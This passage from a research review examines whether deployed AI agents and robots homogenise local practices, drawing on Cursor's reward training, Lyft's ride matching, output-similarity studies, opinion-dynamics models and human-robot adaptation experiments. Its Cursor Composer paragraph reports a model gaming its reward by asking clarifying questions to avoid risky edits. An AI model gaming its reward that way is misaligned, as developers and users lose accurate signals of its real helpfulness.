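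They illustrate the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

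The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use. The improvement came almost entirely from fewer unwanted suggestions. This helps anyone trying to concentrate, but it is a modest kind of learning about how people work.

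Tab is clearly not stagnant, since use changes its weights. It may not be generic either. It reads the code around the cursor, so training on everyone's decisions could teach it a general skill, such as following whatever naming convention a project already uses.

Still, an agent can learn what people accept without learning how a particular place works. A programmer may accept a suggestion that runs correctly but ignores a team custom, because rewriting it isn't worth the effort. The model then gets the same reward as if it had respected the custom. Acceptance can also rise because programmers have come to write the way the model suggests, so a rising acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the model has adapted to them. Tab also has one default model for its many users, and a central update may not preserve any local differences.

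GitHub built its Copilot coding assistant to achieve the highest acceptance rate possible, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, according to *The road to better completions*. It now also trains Copilot to suggest code that users keep after accepting it. Keeping a suggestion is better evidence that it fits than accepting it, although programmers can keep code out of convenience too.

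Cursor has extended its method to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also found ways to earn reward without helping. At one stage it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Composer had adapted to its users in a way none of them had asked for, and the team changed the reward after noticing the fall in edits. At the time of the post, Cursor was still exploring how to tailor Composer to organisations with unusual coding patterns.

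### Lyft learns place by place

Behdin and colleagues' second example, Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, does learn about particular places. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first documented ride-matching algorithm to learn in real time. Earlier systems typically learned from historical records and then kept the result unchanged for perhaps a week.

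The algorithm maintains an estimate, $V(s)$, of how much a driver at a given place and time, $s$, can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn \$300 and another earns \$150, the value of that starting point is \$225. After matching a driver to a trip, the algorithm updates the estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^d V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

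Here $r$ is the fare, $s'$ is the driver's situation at the destination, and $d$ is the length of the trip. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later earnings count for less, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose the Oakland driver gets a \$45 fare to a part of San Francisco where the estimated value is \$200. If we ignore the discount, Oakland's value based on this trip is \$245, which is \$20 more than the estimate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate rises by \$2 to \$227.

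These small corrections, repeated across a city, produce a map of local conditions. In San Francisco, only downtown has high values at night, but a much larger area has them on a busy weekday morning. In Miami, values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when more people wanted rides and fewer drivers were available, and matched them again before the week was over.

Lyft tested the method in 2021 by switching it on and off for a month in all its regions. It could not give the method to only half the users, because moving their drivers around would have affected everyone else. With the method on, the number of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and riders cancelled 3% less often. The company estimated the extra revenue at more than \$30 million a year and adopted the method everywhere.

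In Kuehn and colleagues' terms, this algorithm is general rather than generic, because one procedure leads to different decisions in different cities. But it learns about a place only through fares, trips and the positions of cars. If drivers waiting at an airport had an informal custom of giving the next long trip to whoever had waited longest, the algorithm would have no record of it and could easily override it.

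### Robots after delivery

Household robots are closer to the case Kuehn and colleagues had in mind, and these robots have a harder time learning after delivery. Lyft knows when a trip has ended and what it cost, but Behdin and colleagues note that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, has plenty of instruments to assess it in a factory and gets only sporadic feedback in a home. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to agents with a reliable reward, so it doesn't fully cover the tidying robot, since nobody presses a key to accept where it puts a manuscript.

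*Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) treats learning after deployment as an unsolved problem. The paper imagines a household robot whose owner buys an air fryer, which was not in the robot's training data, six months before the next model update. To study such cases, Yardımcı used GR00T N1.7, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Its developers had released four versions, each with extra training on a different group of ten simulated tasks. Each version succeeded in 74 to 95 of 100 attempts at its own tasks, but in no more than 2 of 100 attempts at any other group. Yardımcı then rewarded one version for reaching unfamiliar situations, hoping it would discover how to do new tasks. In a first pair of training runs, the reward brought no gain on tasks where the robot initially had no success.

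These simulations support the view that learning new tasks after delivery remains difficult, but they do not show what robots sold or leased in 2026 do once they reach a customer. They also complicate the second claim, because a robot can impose one pattern on many places only if the robot works in all of them.

### How alike the outputs are

Language models are used in almost every setting. To measure how similar their answers are, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. A similarity near 1 means two answers are nearly the same, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

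When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models was also high, from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, had a similarity of 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

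Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison behind these figures. A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary next to the 0.11 or so between answers to different requests, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a language, and usually a tone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, for example that time is a river or that time is a thief. Their median similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages that Jiang and colleagues found between models. In the current version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues accept that the comparison with unrelated requests only gives a sense of the scale.

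Some of the effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The figure for the pairs that Jiang and colleagues examined was 61.2%, even though they had used a setting intended to increase variety. A direct count of ideas also shows a strong favourite, the river, which appeared in 90.2% of the metaphors for time from 43 of the original models and 80.5% of those from 15 newer ones. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other topics would probably look less uniform.

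Neither study has a human comparison, so we don't know whether people would do better. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and a group of human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but did not use the results, because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

To test whether a different request would bring more variety, they also told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users can therefore make a model's most common answer somewhat less frequent, if they think to ask.

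All these experiments gave the models requests with no information about a particular place, so they measure how strong a model's default is, but not whether the model would ignore local details if it had them. The evidence for strong defaults is good, and changing supplier may not help much. The evidence that models disregard what people tell them about their circumstances is weaker, and OpenAI's results with memory suggest that models do use this information. If the accountants, the architects and the publisher each ask for a letter welcoming a new client, they will probably get much the same letter, but probably not if each of them first pastes in ten letters that they wrote themselves.

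## Why the side that does not change can set the outcome

An assistant that writes much the same letter for three different offices has a strong default, but that default alone does not change anyone's habits. Steamrolling also requires people to move toward the assistant's behaviour (the third of the six claims) and their practices to become more alike as they do (the fourth). A small model shows how the fourth claim can follow from the third, and what would prevent it. The model is only an illustration, since it assumes that people adapt and its numbers do not come from any real office.

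### One robot, two offices

Suppose the tidying robot puts away any paper that has lain on a desk untouched for five days. Before it arrived, the accountants cleared their desks after two days, because clients' papers are confidential. The publisher's staff left manuscripts out for eight, because reading one takes about that long. Let $x$ be an office's practice, in days, and $s$ the robot's. Each month the office moves a fraction $a$ of the way toward the robot:

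$$x' = x + a(s - x)$$

$x'$ is the practice a month later. The accountants might relax because the robot will catch whatever they forget. The publisher's staff might hurry because manuscripts keep disappearing. With $a = 0.1$ and $s = 5$, the accountants go from 2 days to 2.3 in the first month, and the publisher goes from 8 to 7.7.

Each office's distance from the robot shrinks by a tenth every month, so the gap between the offices does too. After $t$ months the gap is $6 \times 0.9^t$ days, so it falls from 6 days to about 2.1 after 10 months and 0.6 after 22. With a smaller $a$, the offices still converge on the robot's behaviour, but more slowly. At $a = 0.01$ the gap would take about 19 years to fall to 0.6 days, and the office would probably replace the robot before then.

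To see why the robot's practice wins, let the robot move as well, by a fraction $c$ of the distance each month. It and the office then meet at

$$\frac{c\,x_0 + a\,s_0}{a + c}$$

where $x_0$ and $s_0$ are their starting points. If the publisher and the robot give way equally, they meet at 6.5 days. If the robot gives way a tenth as readily as the staff, they meet at about 5.3. If it never gives way, they meet at 5, whether or not five days was a sensible rule. The last case is a unilateral interaction in the sense that Kuehn and colleagues define, and the other two are reciprocal. Their equations leave open how each side responds, so moving a fixed fraction of the way is just one simple way to fill them in.

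### Stubborn agents

Social scientists have used the same arithmetic since the 1950s to study how opinions spread. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) traces it to the social psychologist French and the statistician DeGroot. In the French-DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their current opinion and the opinions they hear. A person who puts all the weight on their own opinion never changes it, and researchers call such a person, or machine, a stubborn agent.

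If a group has one stubborn agent whose influence reaches everybody, the whole group ends up agreeing with it. In one of Proskurnikov and Tempo's examples, four people start with opinions of −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1, and the third is stubborn. All four finish at 0.6, although the average at the start was 0.1. French used the term "social power" for the weight that a person's first opinion has in the group's final one. A lone stubborn agent has all of it, so the other three people's first opinions have no effect on the final one. In *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent*, Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson (2019) proved that the group still converges on the stubborn agent's opinion when each opinion is a random yes or no.

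The influence can be indirect. A bookbinder that has never owned a robot would also drift toward five days if it picked up its habits from the publisher.

If two stubborn agents disagree, full agreement is impossible, and a person who listens equally to both settles halfway between them. So offices that bought robots from rival makers might stay different from each other, but only if the robots behaved differently. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they would. The researchers asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts from human-written texts on contested topics, while keeping the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, and models from different families mostly shifted them in similar directions.

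Averaging models are known to predict too much agreement. The psychologist Robert Abelson ran into this problem with an early version, and the review *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) begins with a question the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked in 1997: if people become more alike when they interact, why do differences persist? Anyone who uses averaging alone to argue that steamrolling happens has to answer the same question.

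### A pull toward what suits each office

One answer, modelled in *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990), is that people can keep giving some weight to their starting views however long the discussion lasts. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported this model, while many rival models lack such support.

In the office model, the counterpart is a pull of strength $b$ toward $\theta$, the practice that suits the office:

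$$x' = x + a(s - x) + b(\theta - x)$$

The office stops moving when the two pulls cancel, which happens at

$$x = \frac{a s + b\theta}{a + b}$$

Suppose two days really does suit the accountants and eight the publisher, and that $b = 0.05$, half the strength of the robot's pull. The accountants settle at $(0.5 + 0.1)/0.15 = 4$ days and the publisher at $(0.5 + 0.4)/0.15 = 6$. The gap between them shrinks from 6 days to 2, a third of its original size.

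In general, the share of the gap that survives is $b/(a+b)$, which does not depend on the robot's setting, $s$. A robot that waited nine days would pull the offices to about 6.7 and 8.7, and the gap would again be 2. The setting therefore changes where the offices end up but not how alike they become, which depends on the relative strength of the two pulls. If $b$ were 0.2, two thirds of the gap would survive. The result then depends on how willing people are to switch to a machine's way, which researchers have measured in experiments, and on how hard it is for them to switch.

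### Learning from one office or from all of them

Suppose first that each office has its own robot, which learns by moving a tenth of the way toward that office's practice every month. At the publisher, the staff begin to hurry and the robot begins to wait longer. But the staff still need eight days for a manuscript, so they keep drifting back toward eight, and the robot follows. They settle only when both are at eight days. The accountants and their robot likewise settle at two, so the full six-day gap between the offices remains.

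They take a while to get there. The publisher's practice drops to about 6.9 days around the tenth month before climbing back, and the accountants' rises to about 3.1. A researcher who visited only at ten months would find the offices converging and could easily mistake this for steamrolling.

Suppose instead that one shared system controls every robot and follows the average practice of all the offices. The average of 2 and 8 days is 5, which is already the robots' setting, so the setting doesn't change. The offices settle at 4 and 6 days, which also average 5. The gap between them is 2 days, the same as with a robot that never learned, and it would still be 2 days if the maker updated the system every two hours.

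Central learning can still correct a bad setting. If the shared robot started at nine days, it would eventually come down to five, and the offices would move from 6.7 and 8.7 days to 4 and 6. Their total distance from what suits them would fall from 5.3 days to 4. But only the accountants would benefit, and the publisher would end up 2 days from what suits it instead of 0.7.

In this model, then, updating the agent preserves local differences in full only if it adapts to each office separately. Even that depends on $b$, because if nothing pulled the offices back, each office and its robot would settle halfway between their starting points, at 3.5 and 6.5 days, and half the gap would disappear permanently.

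A maker might be able to protect variety by giving different offices different robots. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, a 2026 study of many people creating things with the same AI agent, found that more diverse agent policies and finer-grained interaction can help preserve variety across a population. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) distinguishes two ways to vary recommendations to scientists: choosing at random among several good options, and tailoring each recommendation to its recipient.

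In the office model, suppose the maker has one robot set at 2 days and another at 8. If the accountants get the first and the publisher the second, both offices keep the practice that suits them. If the maker swaps the robots, the accountants settle at 6 days and the publisher at 4. The gap between the offices is again 2 days, so a measure of diversity would give the same result as with the shared robot, but each office is twice as far from the practice that suits it as it was with that robot.

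*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) also favours local systems, for a different reason. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues start from the French-DeGroot model and add an AI system that averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Each person begins with one piece of private evidence, and the researchers ask how close the final consensus comes to the average of everyone's evidence.

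When a single global system replaces two local ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand knowledge of a topic, the consensus becomes less accurate on at least one topic. This happens because the global system uses one set of weights for everything. Giving more weight to the group that knows about hospitals improves accuracy on hospitals but reduces it on whatever the other group knows about.

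When the global system updates too quickly, almost no choice of weights improves accuracy across the whole range of conditions that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, because the system keeps relearning beliefs it has just helped to form. These results are about the accuracy of beliefs, not their variety. People in the model have no lasting tendency to return to their own views, so they reach agreement on each topic even with local systems.

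*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) adds some evidence from real choices. It compared people's own choices with those that language-model agents made for them. Agents with personal information kept people more distinct from one another than generic agents did. But they also narrowed the psychological range of each person's choices by 0.18 standard deviations compared with what people chose for themselves, whereas generic agents widened it by 0.29. The difference in distinctness fits the model's contrast between local and shared agents, although the study did not measure whether people changed their habits afterwards. The narrowing is a drawback that the model cannot represent, because it treats each office's practice as a single number, which has no range.

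### When a prediction changes the data

A robot that learns from the offices is learning from people it has already influenced. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of this situation in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

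In ordinary machine learning, an engineer looks for the model with the smallest error on a fixed body of data. Under performative prediction, each model produces its own data once it is in use. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, release the result and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining would return the same model. They proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably well behaved.

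A stable model doesn't always have the smallest error. In a version of their coin example, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody made a prediction, and a higher prediction makes heads somewhat more likely. If that influence is moderate, the stable model predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts about 83%, while the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. Its error is smaller because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. A maker who cared only about accuracy could likewise gain by making offices more predictable, whether or not that suited the offices.

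The shared robot at five days is performatively stable, since the offices average five and retraining returns five, but both offices are two days away from what suits them. If nothing pulled the offices back, every setting would be stable. A nine-day robot would draw everyone to nine days, the new data would show nine, and the robot would look perfectly accurate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn as data arrive will reach stability however people respond. Stability is therefore weak evidence that an agent suits the people who use it.

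*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more optimistic. Hardt splits the outcome into a part that the model causes and a part that does not depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. If a platform's ranking accounts for 90% of whether people click on an item and the item's quality for only 10%, repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality. The general proof needs a correction that stops the model's influence from growing without limit.

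The office model needs no such correction, because its two weights add up to one. Once the publisher has settled, its practice is $\tfrac{1}{3}\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}s$. If the maker retrains the publisher's robot on the publisher's practice alone, waiting for the office to settle each time, the robot's setting goes from 5 to 6, then to about 6.7, then 7.1, and continues toward 8. Each round removes a third of the remaining error. If the robot had 90% of the influence, each round would remove only a tenth, so the setting would still approach 8 but much more slowly, and with no stable signal, retraining would make no progress.

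Hardt's analysis also lets the stable signal differ from one kind of input to another, and retraining then finds the right value for each. One central model can therefore learn two days for the accountants and eight for the publisher if the robot's input identifies the office; otherwise it can learn only the average. Similarly, Cursor Tab could preserve local coding habits with one set of weights, but only as far as the code around the cursor reveals them.

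### What the model leaves out

The model does not include the possibility that an office gives up the robot. If the publisher returns the robot after settling at 6 days, only the pull toward 8 days remains, and the office gets back to about 7.4 days after 22 months. Without that pull, it would keep its new habit. Departures can also make customers appear to converge when none of them has changed. If the offices whose needs differ most from the robot's behaviour give it up first, the remaining customers will be more alike than the original ones. A study of steamrolling would therefore need to follow the offices that leave.

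People can also keep the robot but refuse to adapt much. If both offices resist enough to reduce $a$ from 0.1 to 0.01, the surviving gap rises from 2 days to 5. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) covers models in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. If each office ignored any practice more than two and a half days from its own, neither would respond to the five-day robot, and the whole gap would survive. A limit of three and a half days would let both adapt. Under this rule, a robot close to common practice could draw most offices together and leave a few unusual ones unchanged.

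Workarounds stop the robot's records from reflecting what people do. The publisher's staff could nudge each manuscript every fourth day, which restarts the robot's five-day count. The manuscripts would stay out for eight days, as before, but the staff would have to do some pointless nudging. Local learning would then fail, because a robot that learned from its own records would infer that the staff needed papers every four days. If other offices used different workarounds, they might even become less alike in ways that a single number cannot measure.

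The offices may also influence one another. If each moves 5% of the way toward their shared average every month, on top of the other pulls, the gap settles at 1.5 days instead of 2. Without the robot, the same copying would have reduced the gap to 3 days, so the robot accounts for only part of the convergence.

An AI system's influence can build up when it edits what people say to each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues model such a system on a social network as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. Suppose each edit moves a message a tenth of the way toward the AI's position, and people give 10% of the weight to their original view and the rest to what they hear. In the simplest version of the model, the average opinion eventually moves 47% of the way to the AI's position, because people keep responding to messages that the AI has already shifted. If they give half the weight to their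 original view, the average moves only 9% of the way. In simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the AI's immediate effect.

Finally, the robot's way may be better than what the offices did before. The calculations so far assume that two and eight days suited them, but perhaps the accountants were tidying needlessly and the publisher was slow. If five days suits both, then $\theta = 5$ for each, and the offices would converge even without a robot as they discovered this. After 10 months the gap would be about 3.6 days without the robot and 1.2 with it. A local robot that copied its office would not speed this up, because it would copy the bad habit too. James March's model of organisational learning addresses the further problem of whether offices that had converged could still discover something better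 than five days.

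## When people adapt to a machine and when they do not

In practice, only some people adapt to a robot, although in the office model everyone moves some way toward it every month. The best controlled evidence on why people differ comes from tasks lasting a few minutes, in which a person and a robot start with different plans. Workplace studies follow people for longer, but causes are harder to isolate in them.

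### The chance of giving way

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a simple model of how a person responds to a robot that disagrees. In its standard example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensors a clear view of the exit, or so that the robot faces away from the door. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

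After a disagreement, the person switches to the robot's way with probability $\alpha$, which the model calls adaptability, and otherwise sticks to their own. Someone with $\alpha = 0$ never switches, and someone with $\alpha = 1$ switches at once. If the robot never changes direction, the chance that a person is still holding out after $t$ rounds is

$$(1-\alpha)^t$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, 75% of people would still be holding out after one round, 42% after three and 10% after eight. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the figures would be 25%, under 2% and roughly one in 65,000. In a large group where everyone had the same $\alpha$, the share of holdouts would follow the same formula as the gap between the two offices, with $\alpha$ in place of $a$.

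The robot in this research has to estimate a new partner's $\alpha$. It starts by treating five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, as equally likely, so the average is 0.5. The average falls to 0.25 if the person holds out once, and to about 0.17 if they hold out a second time (ignoring a small allowance for random moves). When the estimate is low enough, the robot gives way and they finish the task in the person's preferred direction.

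"Bounded memory" is the assumption that people react only to the last few moves. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, first tried a memory of one move in a pilot with 30 people. In 23% of cases the person and the robot kept switching directions at the same time, and the robot wrongly classed stubborn people as adaptable. The main experiment therefore used a memory of three moves.

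### Turning a table

That experiment took place online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn a simulated table and watched videos of the result. The instructions made the worse direction look closer, and the researchers kept only the people who preferred it at the start. Each participant worked with one of three versions of the robot:

- A fixed robot always turned the table so that it would face the door.
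- A cross-trained robot swapped roles with the participant to learn their preference, then acted on what it had learned.
- A mutually adapting robot began by turning toward the door, but gave way to people who seemed unlikely to switch.

Everyone switched to the fixed robot's direction. With the mutually adapting robot 57% switched, compared with 26% for the cross-trained one.

The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the table would not move until the participant agreed with the robot. The study also discarded incomplete sessions, so its results would omit anyone who gave up in frustration, and in an office those people would stop using the robot.

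Participants rated the fixed robot as less trustworthy than the mutually adapting one, although the difference was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$). They were about equally satisfied with both, perhaps because they spent so little time with either. A fifth of those who worked with the fixed robot commented, for example, that it was "poorly designed". The mutually adapting robot had drawn more people away from their first choice than the cross-trained one, but participants trusted it no less.

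### Learning to hold out

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who saw the robot give way would come to trust it and then be more willing to follow it. They had 43 people do the table task in two parts with the mutually adapting robot, and reset its estimate of $\alpha$ between the parts. Among people who had not followed the robot in the first part, trust in it rose, but so did confidence in their own ability to do the task, and only 13% of them switched to following it in the second. Everyone who had followed the robot in the first part did so again. The share of people following the robot rose from 47% to 53%, which could easily be chance.

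A further 58 people did the table task and then met the robot in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had held out in the table task, 79% held out again. Some said they expected the robot to move, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." But stubborn people would hold out in both tasks whatever the robot did, so the experiment can't show how much of this behaviour people had learned from the table task. Only half of those who had followed the robot in the table task did so in the hallway. Some of the others said they were already on the correct side, since people should walk on the right. So people's willingness to adapt depends partly on the task, and a local custom can reduce it.

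Predictions about a whole population need to account for differences between people. When 65 people did only the hallway task, 48% switched sides. The switchers' estimated $\alpha$ averaged 0.85, and everyone else's averaged 0.07. If everyone had the overall average of about 0.44, only 6% would still be holding out after five rounds with a robot that never gave way. With two groups at 0.85 and 0.07, about 36% would still be holding out, nearly all of them from the low-$\alpha$ group. Half of a steamrolling machine's users might therefore adapt quickly and the other half slowly. In the model, any $\alpha$ above zero is enough for even the slow half to give way eventually, if the machine stays that long.

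### A robot arm that can ignore its user

In the table task, neither side could finish without the other. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that could finish without the person's help. The researchers asked 51 local people to clear two bottles from a table by steering a real robotic arm with a joystick. Only the arm's movements affected the task, so its software could override the joystick. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then set the other bottle as the robot's goal.

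A compliant arm followed the joystick toward whichever bottle the user wanted, and only 2 of its 17 users changed bottles during three trials. The mutually adapting arm moved toward the other bottle unless the user seemed determined, and 9 of its 16 users had switched to that bottle by the last trial. Since so few people switched with the compliant arm, most of these 9 were responding to the robot.

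A third arm always went to its own bottle. People trusted it significantly less than the mutually adapting arm, which they trusted about as much as the compliant one. The fixed arm also scored best on performance, but Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that it did so by definition. The researchers had awarded 11 points for the robot's bottle and 10 for the person's, though the bottles stood in symmetrical positions on the table.

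This arrangement shows that people will switch to a machine's way without seeing any benefit in it. It also shows that a machine's way can prevail even if nobody adapts, because an arm with fixed behaviour reaches its bottle whatever the user does with the joystick. The tidying robot could also prevail to some extent if it worked at night, because the publisher's manuscripts would be in its order every morning. That would count as steamrolling only if the staff began to work that way themselves.

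### Asking instead of pushing

A robot can also tell people what it is trying to do. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, repeated the table task with 151 people. When the robot communicated only through its movements, 60% switched. When it could also give the command "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched, and their trust was about the same.

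Having the robot explain itself worked less well. A robot that said "I think I know the best way of doing the task" persuaded 79% of participants, which was not significantly more than movement alone. Trust in this robot did not reliably match trust in the silent one, and several participants doubted that it knew the best way. Removing "I think" raised the figure to 90%, again not a significant change. Participants could act on the command immediately, but they had no way to check the robot's claim. They also had little reason to refuse, since they had no stake in which way a simulated table went, whereas an editor who cares about a manuscript might be much less willing to comply.

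The best numbers on who gives way still come from these experiments, which are about a decade old and paired strangers with a robot for a few minutes. Long-term studies remain scarce. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and found that 12 documented people adapting to AI, 8 documented AI adapting to people, and 7 documented both. In the other 23, nobody adapted. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode. The works were chosen to cover a wide range of mechanisms, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. A 2025 review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, still includes the original 69-person table experiment among its examples of two-way adaptation, alongside a 2005 navigation experiment with seven participants.

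### Changing the software or changing the routine

Workers can get someone to alter the machine, which the people with the table could not do. Paul Leonardi studied engineers at a US car maker as they developed and used new crash-simulation software. The engineers chose to reorganise their work, which led to changes in the software. Leonardi calls this gradual interlocking of people's choices and a technology's features "imbrication".

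In his account, people tend to change a technology if it seems to stand in the way of something they want to do, and to change their routine if the technology seems to make something new possible. At the publisher, staff who see the robot's five-day rule as an obstacle would want to reset it to eight. But if they discover that the robot can fetch any manuscript it has filed, they might give up their piles. Their practice would move toward the robot's in that case too, and they would regard the change as an improvement.

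The car maker had developed its software for its own engineers, so their complaints could lead to a new version. An office that rents a robot from a distant manufacturer has no such influence. Staff who see an obstacle they cannot remove can only adapt, work around the robot or do without it. Leonardi's account therefore helps to explain why central control of a machine would favour steamrolling, although he studied a case where users had more say.

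People may not change their routines for a useful tool if their first experience of it doesn't match what they have heard. In *Why Do People Reject New Technologies and Stymie Organizational Changes*, Leonardi (2009) describes how engineers at a car maker rejected a simulation tool although they favoured the change it was meant to bring about. The tool automated the preparation and processing for each simulation, which would have left the engineers more time for analysis, the part of the job they enjoyed. According to Northwestern University, where Leonardi worked, the software was helpful. Leonardi attributes the rejection to a mismatch between what the engineers had gathered about the software from managers, coworkers and customers and what they found when they used it.

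### A short time to adjust

People are most likely to change a new technology soon after it arrives. In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied new process technologies in three manufacturing and service organisations. They found that users explored and modified the technology for a fairly brief period after its introduction. Its use then became more routine, which limited further changes.

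A companion article, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, describes an initial burst of activity that declines sharply after the first few months. People come to take the technology and their habits around it for granted, and turn to ordinary production. Later they may return to unresolved problems or meet new ones, which brings further spurts of change.

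This pattern could help or hinder steamrolling. If the publisher's staff spend the first few months learning the robot's system and nobody asks for a different setting, the robot's way may become normal. But people can also settle into habits before they have adapted very far. If all adjustment in the simplest version of the office model stopped after three months, the gap between the accountants and the publisher would have shrunk only from 6 days to 4.4. The model assumes a steady drift toward the robot, so it probably overstates convergence wherever adjustment comes in bursts.

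Orlikowski's later work describes more gradual change. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time* summarises her study of a firm where new ways of working kept emerging, many of which nobody had anticipated. She thought that the particular changes depended heavily on the firm but that continuing adaptation was likely to occur elsewhere, so a hardened routine is not necessarily permanent.

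Firms face the same choice on a larger scale when they buy software to run their orders, stock and accounts. The software comes with a particular way of doing each job, and the firm can either pay programmers to customise it or change its own procedures to fit. Customising lets the firm keep its existing practices, but it may have to repeat some of the work when the supplier releases a new version. Changing procedures can look cheaper because much of the work falls on staff, who have to learn the new ones.

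In *Repairing Routines*, Kahrau studied how people's routines changed after a firm introduced such a system. Practices that people used to cope with the changeover itself were more likely to disappear, while changes that accommodated the new system most likely persisted. This fits the idea that accommodations last longer than the situation that prompted them, but it does not show how often firms reorganise around a system rather than customise it, or whether different firms end up working alike.

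Employers can require staff to use a system, but staff do not always comply. *Deviant Affordances*, an article on information technology at work, notes that employees frequently use mobile devices and outside cloud services that company policy forbids, because these tools help them meet the organisation's goals. An official robot or assistant may therefore have to compete with other tools even when the rules forbid them.

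### Paying people to be original

The clearest recent evidence that circumstances affect how much people rely on a machine comes from two randomised writing trials with preregistered main comparisons, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026). In the first, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. In each trial, half the participants wrote alone and half had a chat assistant, which was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in the first trial. Those with the assistant had to use it at least once but could ignore its answers.

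Jo and Raghavan also varied how writers could earn a bonus. Half competed for a limited number of bonuses, which went to the most original submissions. The others could all earn one by scoring well enough on a marking scheme for technical quality, such as how well a story was organised or how clearly a pitch conveyed the camera's features.

Under both schemes, people with the assistant generally wrote more similar texts than people who wrote alone. The difference was significant in 19 of 28 tests, which covered seven main measures of similarity across the two trials. But rewarding originality made the assisted texts less alike. In the camera trial, assisted pitches were significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. In the smaller story trial, most differences were in the same direction but not significant. Originality pay did not make assisted writing as varied as unassisted writing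 in either trial.

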